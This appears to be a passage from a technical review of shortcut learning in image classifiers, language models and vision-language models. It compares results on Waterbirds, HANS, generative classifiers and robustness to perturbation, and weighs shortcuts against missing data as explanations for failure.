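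Tests that swap two ordinary backgrounds avoid this problem. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of water and land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of the water birds on water and 70.1% of them on land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP did better on both kinds of bird when the background matched, as the shortcut account predicts. In a similar test with photographs of crabs and spiders, *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that CLIP labelled only about 42% of the spiders on beaches correctly. A model that merely lacked experience of spiders should have scored about 50% by guessing, so the beach evidently made CLIP more likely to answer "crab".

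### Word overlap in HANS and in ordinary questions

A language test for a shortcut can easily test something else as well. HANS tests whether a model answers "entailed" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared HANS with ordinary MultiNLI questions in which more than 80% of the second sentence's words also appear in the first. The table shows accuracy on the questions where "entailed" is the wrong answer.

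| Model trained on MultiNLI | HANS | Ordinary questions with high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

If RoBERTa relied only on word overlap, it would fail on both sets. Joshi and colleagues explain that the HANS questions also require an understanding of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs like "probably". Part of the failure on HANS therefore comes from having too few training examples of these constructions.

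The 93.6% may overstate how well RoBERTa avoids relying on word overlap, though. When two sentences share nearly all their words, the extra word is often "not", because the people who wrote these questions tended to produce contradictions by negating the first sentence. A model could therefore reject "entailed" just because one sentence contains a negation, which is another shortcut. Neither set cleanly measures how much RoBERTa depends on word overlap.

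Joshi and colleagues also object to treating every such cue as something a model should ignore. They describe a cue by two probabilities. Let $Y(X=x)$ be the label that an example would have if someone set the feature $X$ to the value $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X\neq x)\neq y \mid X=x,\ Y=y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X=x)=y \mid X\neq x,\ Y\neq y\big).$$

A cue's probability of necessity is the chance that changing it would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge the sentence but can't determine the label from it alone. Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary but insufficient cues from a model's internal representation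 significantly hurt its accuracy.

By these definitions, a photograph's background is closer to the director's name, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. That makes shortcuts easier to identify in pictures than in text. It also helps explain why language models can fail a challenge set that tests reliance on word overlap but do well on ordinary sentences with the same overlap.

### Changing what the model learns to predict

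If the training objective causes shortcuts, a different objective should reduce them even when the data and the model's size stay the same. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this. An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, how likely the whole input is for each label, and chooses

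$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\, p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

They suspected that discriminative training runs out of things to learn from. With two classes, if the model's score for the correct label is $s$ and its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the usual penalty is $-\ln p$, and

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p).$$

At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5, so each example pushes the score with a strength of about 0.5. Once the model can give "cow" a probability of 0.99 from the grass alone, the push from each picture of a cow on grass falls to 0.01. The model can then learn almost nothing about cows from those pictures, and it may memorise the few pictures of cows on beaches one by one. A generative classifier must still account for the cow, because it has to predict the whole picture.

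Measurements on a set of online comments agree with this. The discriminative model's learning signal from comments that fit the misleading cue vanished quickly. The generative model's signal stayed level or rose slightly, and was about the same whether or not a comment fit the cue.

The comparison of the two kinds of classifier used five datasets. The shifted score below is accuracy on data from a new source or on the group where the cue is most misleading.

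| Dataset | Misleading cue | Ordinary test: discriminative | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted test: discriminative | Shifted test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tumours) | Hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Region and date | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
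| CivilComments (toxicity) | Group mentioned | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier scored highest on every shifted test, but on Waterbirds and FMoW its lead may just reflect better overall accuracy rather than avoidance of the shortcut, because it lay on the same line relating in-distribution to shifted accuracy as the discriminative models. It showed clear effective robustness only on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon. On CelebA, a discriminative model trained on rebalanced data scored 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier.

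Model size did not explain the differences. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 did not improve the discriminative models on the image tests. The cleanest comparison was on the online comments, where both objectives used the same network. The discriminative version scored 35.7% on the worst group and the generative version 61.4%, although the generative version was nearly 12 points worse on the ordinary test. Training the discriminative model to also predict the text, without conditioning on the label, did not help.

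The size comparison is too narrow to show whether scale removes shortcuts. ResNet-152 has only about twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and every network was trained from scratch on a fairly small dataset. CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of varied images, recognised 70.1% of water birds on land without any training on Waterbirds, more than twice the discriminative ResNets' score on their worst group.

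Generative classifiers also have limits. They must evaluate the input once for every possible label, which makes the image versions too slow for most uses. In a simplified mathematical setting, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers did better than discriminative ones only when the real feature was a consistent guide to the label. When they made that feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. They report no results on ImageNet-A, but they cite earlier work in which a generative classifier trained only on ImageNet did better there than expected from its accuracy on ordinary data.

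### Larger vision-language models under small changes

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger chat models give more consistent answers. They shifted, padded, shrank or rotated the pictures in a multiple-choice test, or wrote a phrase such as "Answer is B" on them, and counted how often the model's choice changed.

| Model | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Pictures for which some change altered the answer |
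|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The larger models generally changed more answers from wrong to right and also more from right to wrong. Wani and colleagues infer that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. The net effect on accuracy can be tiny. Small sideways shifts made the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model lose 694 correct answers and gain 618, out of almost 28,000 trials.

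Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, either. The smallest LLaVA model changed its answers least, but its accuracy was 33.0%, barely better than guessing among four options. A model that always picked "A" would never change its answer. Some changes to the input could also alter the correct answer, such as rotating a picture by 30 degrees when the question is about position.

Most of these changes don't add or remove a cue, so they show instability rather than reliance on a shortcut, but the written phrases are an exception. "Answer is B" and similar phrases changed 20.3% of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's answers, compared with 12.4% for random letters and 8.4% for an empty box. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 31.6%, 19.8% and 14.8%. The larger model was less stable under all three, and the gap between meaningful phrases and random letters also grew, from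 about 8 percentage points to 12. Scale may have strengthened the cue here, perhaps because the larger model was better at following written instructions. The Qwen models with 2 and 8 billion parameters responded to the phrases about equally often.

### Where scale or reasoning helped

Some results favour larger models more clearly. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP models for internal components that respond to the wrong thing and found more than 220 cases. The cases involved ambiguous words ("crane" the bird and the machine), text in the picture and misleading surroundings. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at ranking true members of a class above pictures that contained only the misleading cue. They also ranked true members above unrelated pictures better, so this gain too may be part of a general improvement.

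The HANS scores of the Qwen2.5 models described earlier are the best example of a shortcut that nearly disappeared, but only one version of it weakened much with scale. The larger models did much better on sentences where a complete clause is repeated, and hardly any better where another continuous stretch of words is repeated.

All those Qwen models reasoned step by step, so their scores don't show what reasoning added. On CounterCount's pictures of altered objects, turning reasoning on improved four open models' scores only slightly. Reasoning can help a model that defaults to the familiar answer despite having registered the relevant detail, but it can't recover a detail that the image encoder never passed on.

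### Separating shortcuts from missing data

Resolution is the easiest rival explanation to isolate. In the size-matched crops, larger objects account for about a third of ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-A. Separating a misleading background from poor framing is harder, because every crop changes both. A better experiment would keep the object's size and position and replace the background with plain grey. A rise in accuracy would mean the background had been misleading the model, while accuracy that stayed low would mean the model could not recognise the object even without distraction.

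Missing data and shortcuts also overlap as explanations. A model learns that snow means polar bear because its training pictures contain too few polar bears on grass, and adding enough of them would remove the advantage of relying on snow. The two explanations still imply different remedies. If the data lacks variety, more pictures from the same sources should eventually help, since some will show bears on grass. If a model learns only the first cue that suffices, those few pictures will have little effect unless developers change the proportions of the data or the training objective. CLIP models trained on carefully filtered data do better, as do generative classifiers trained on the same data as the models they were compared with, and both results favour the second explanation. But the CLIP models also differ in accuracy, and the generative classifiers have not yet been compared at anything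 near the scale of current models.
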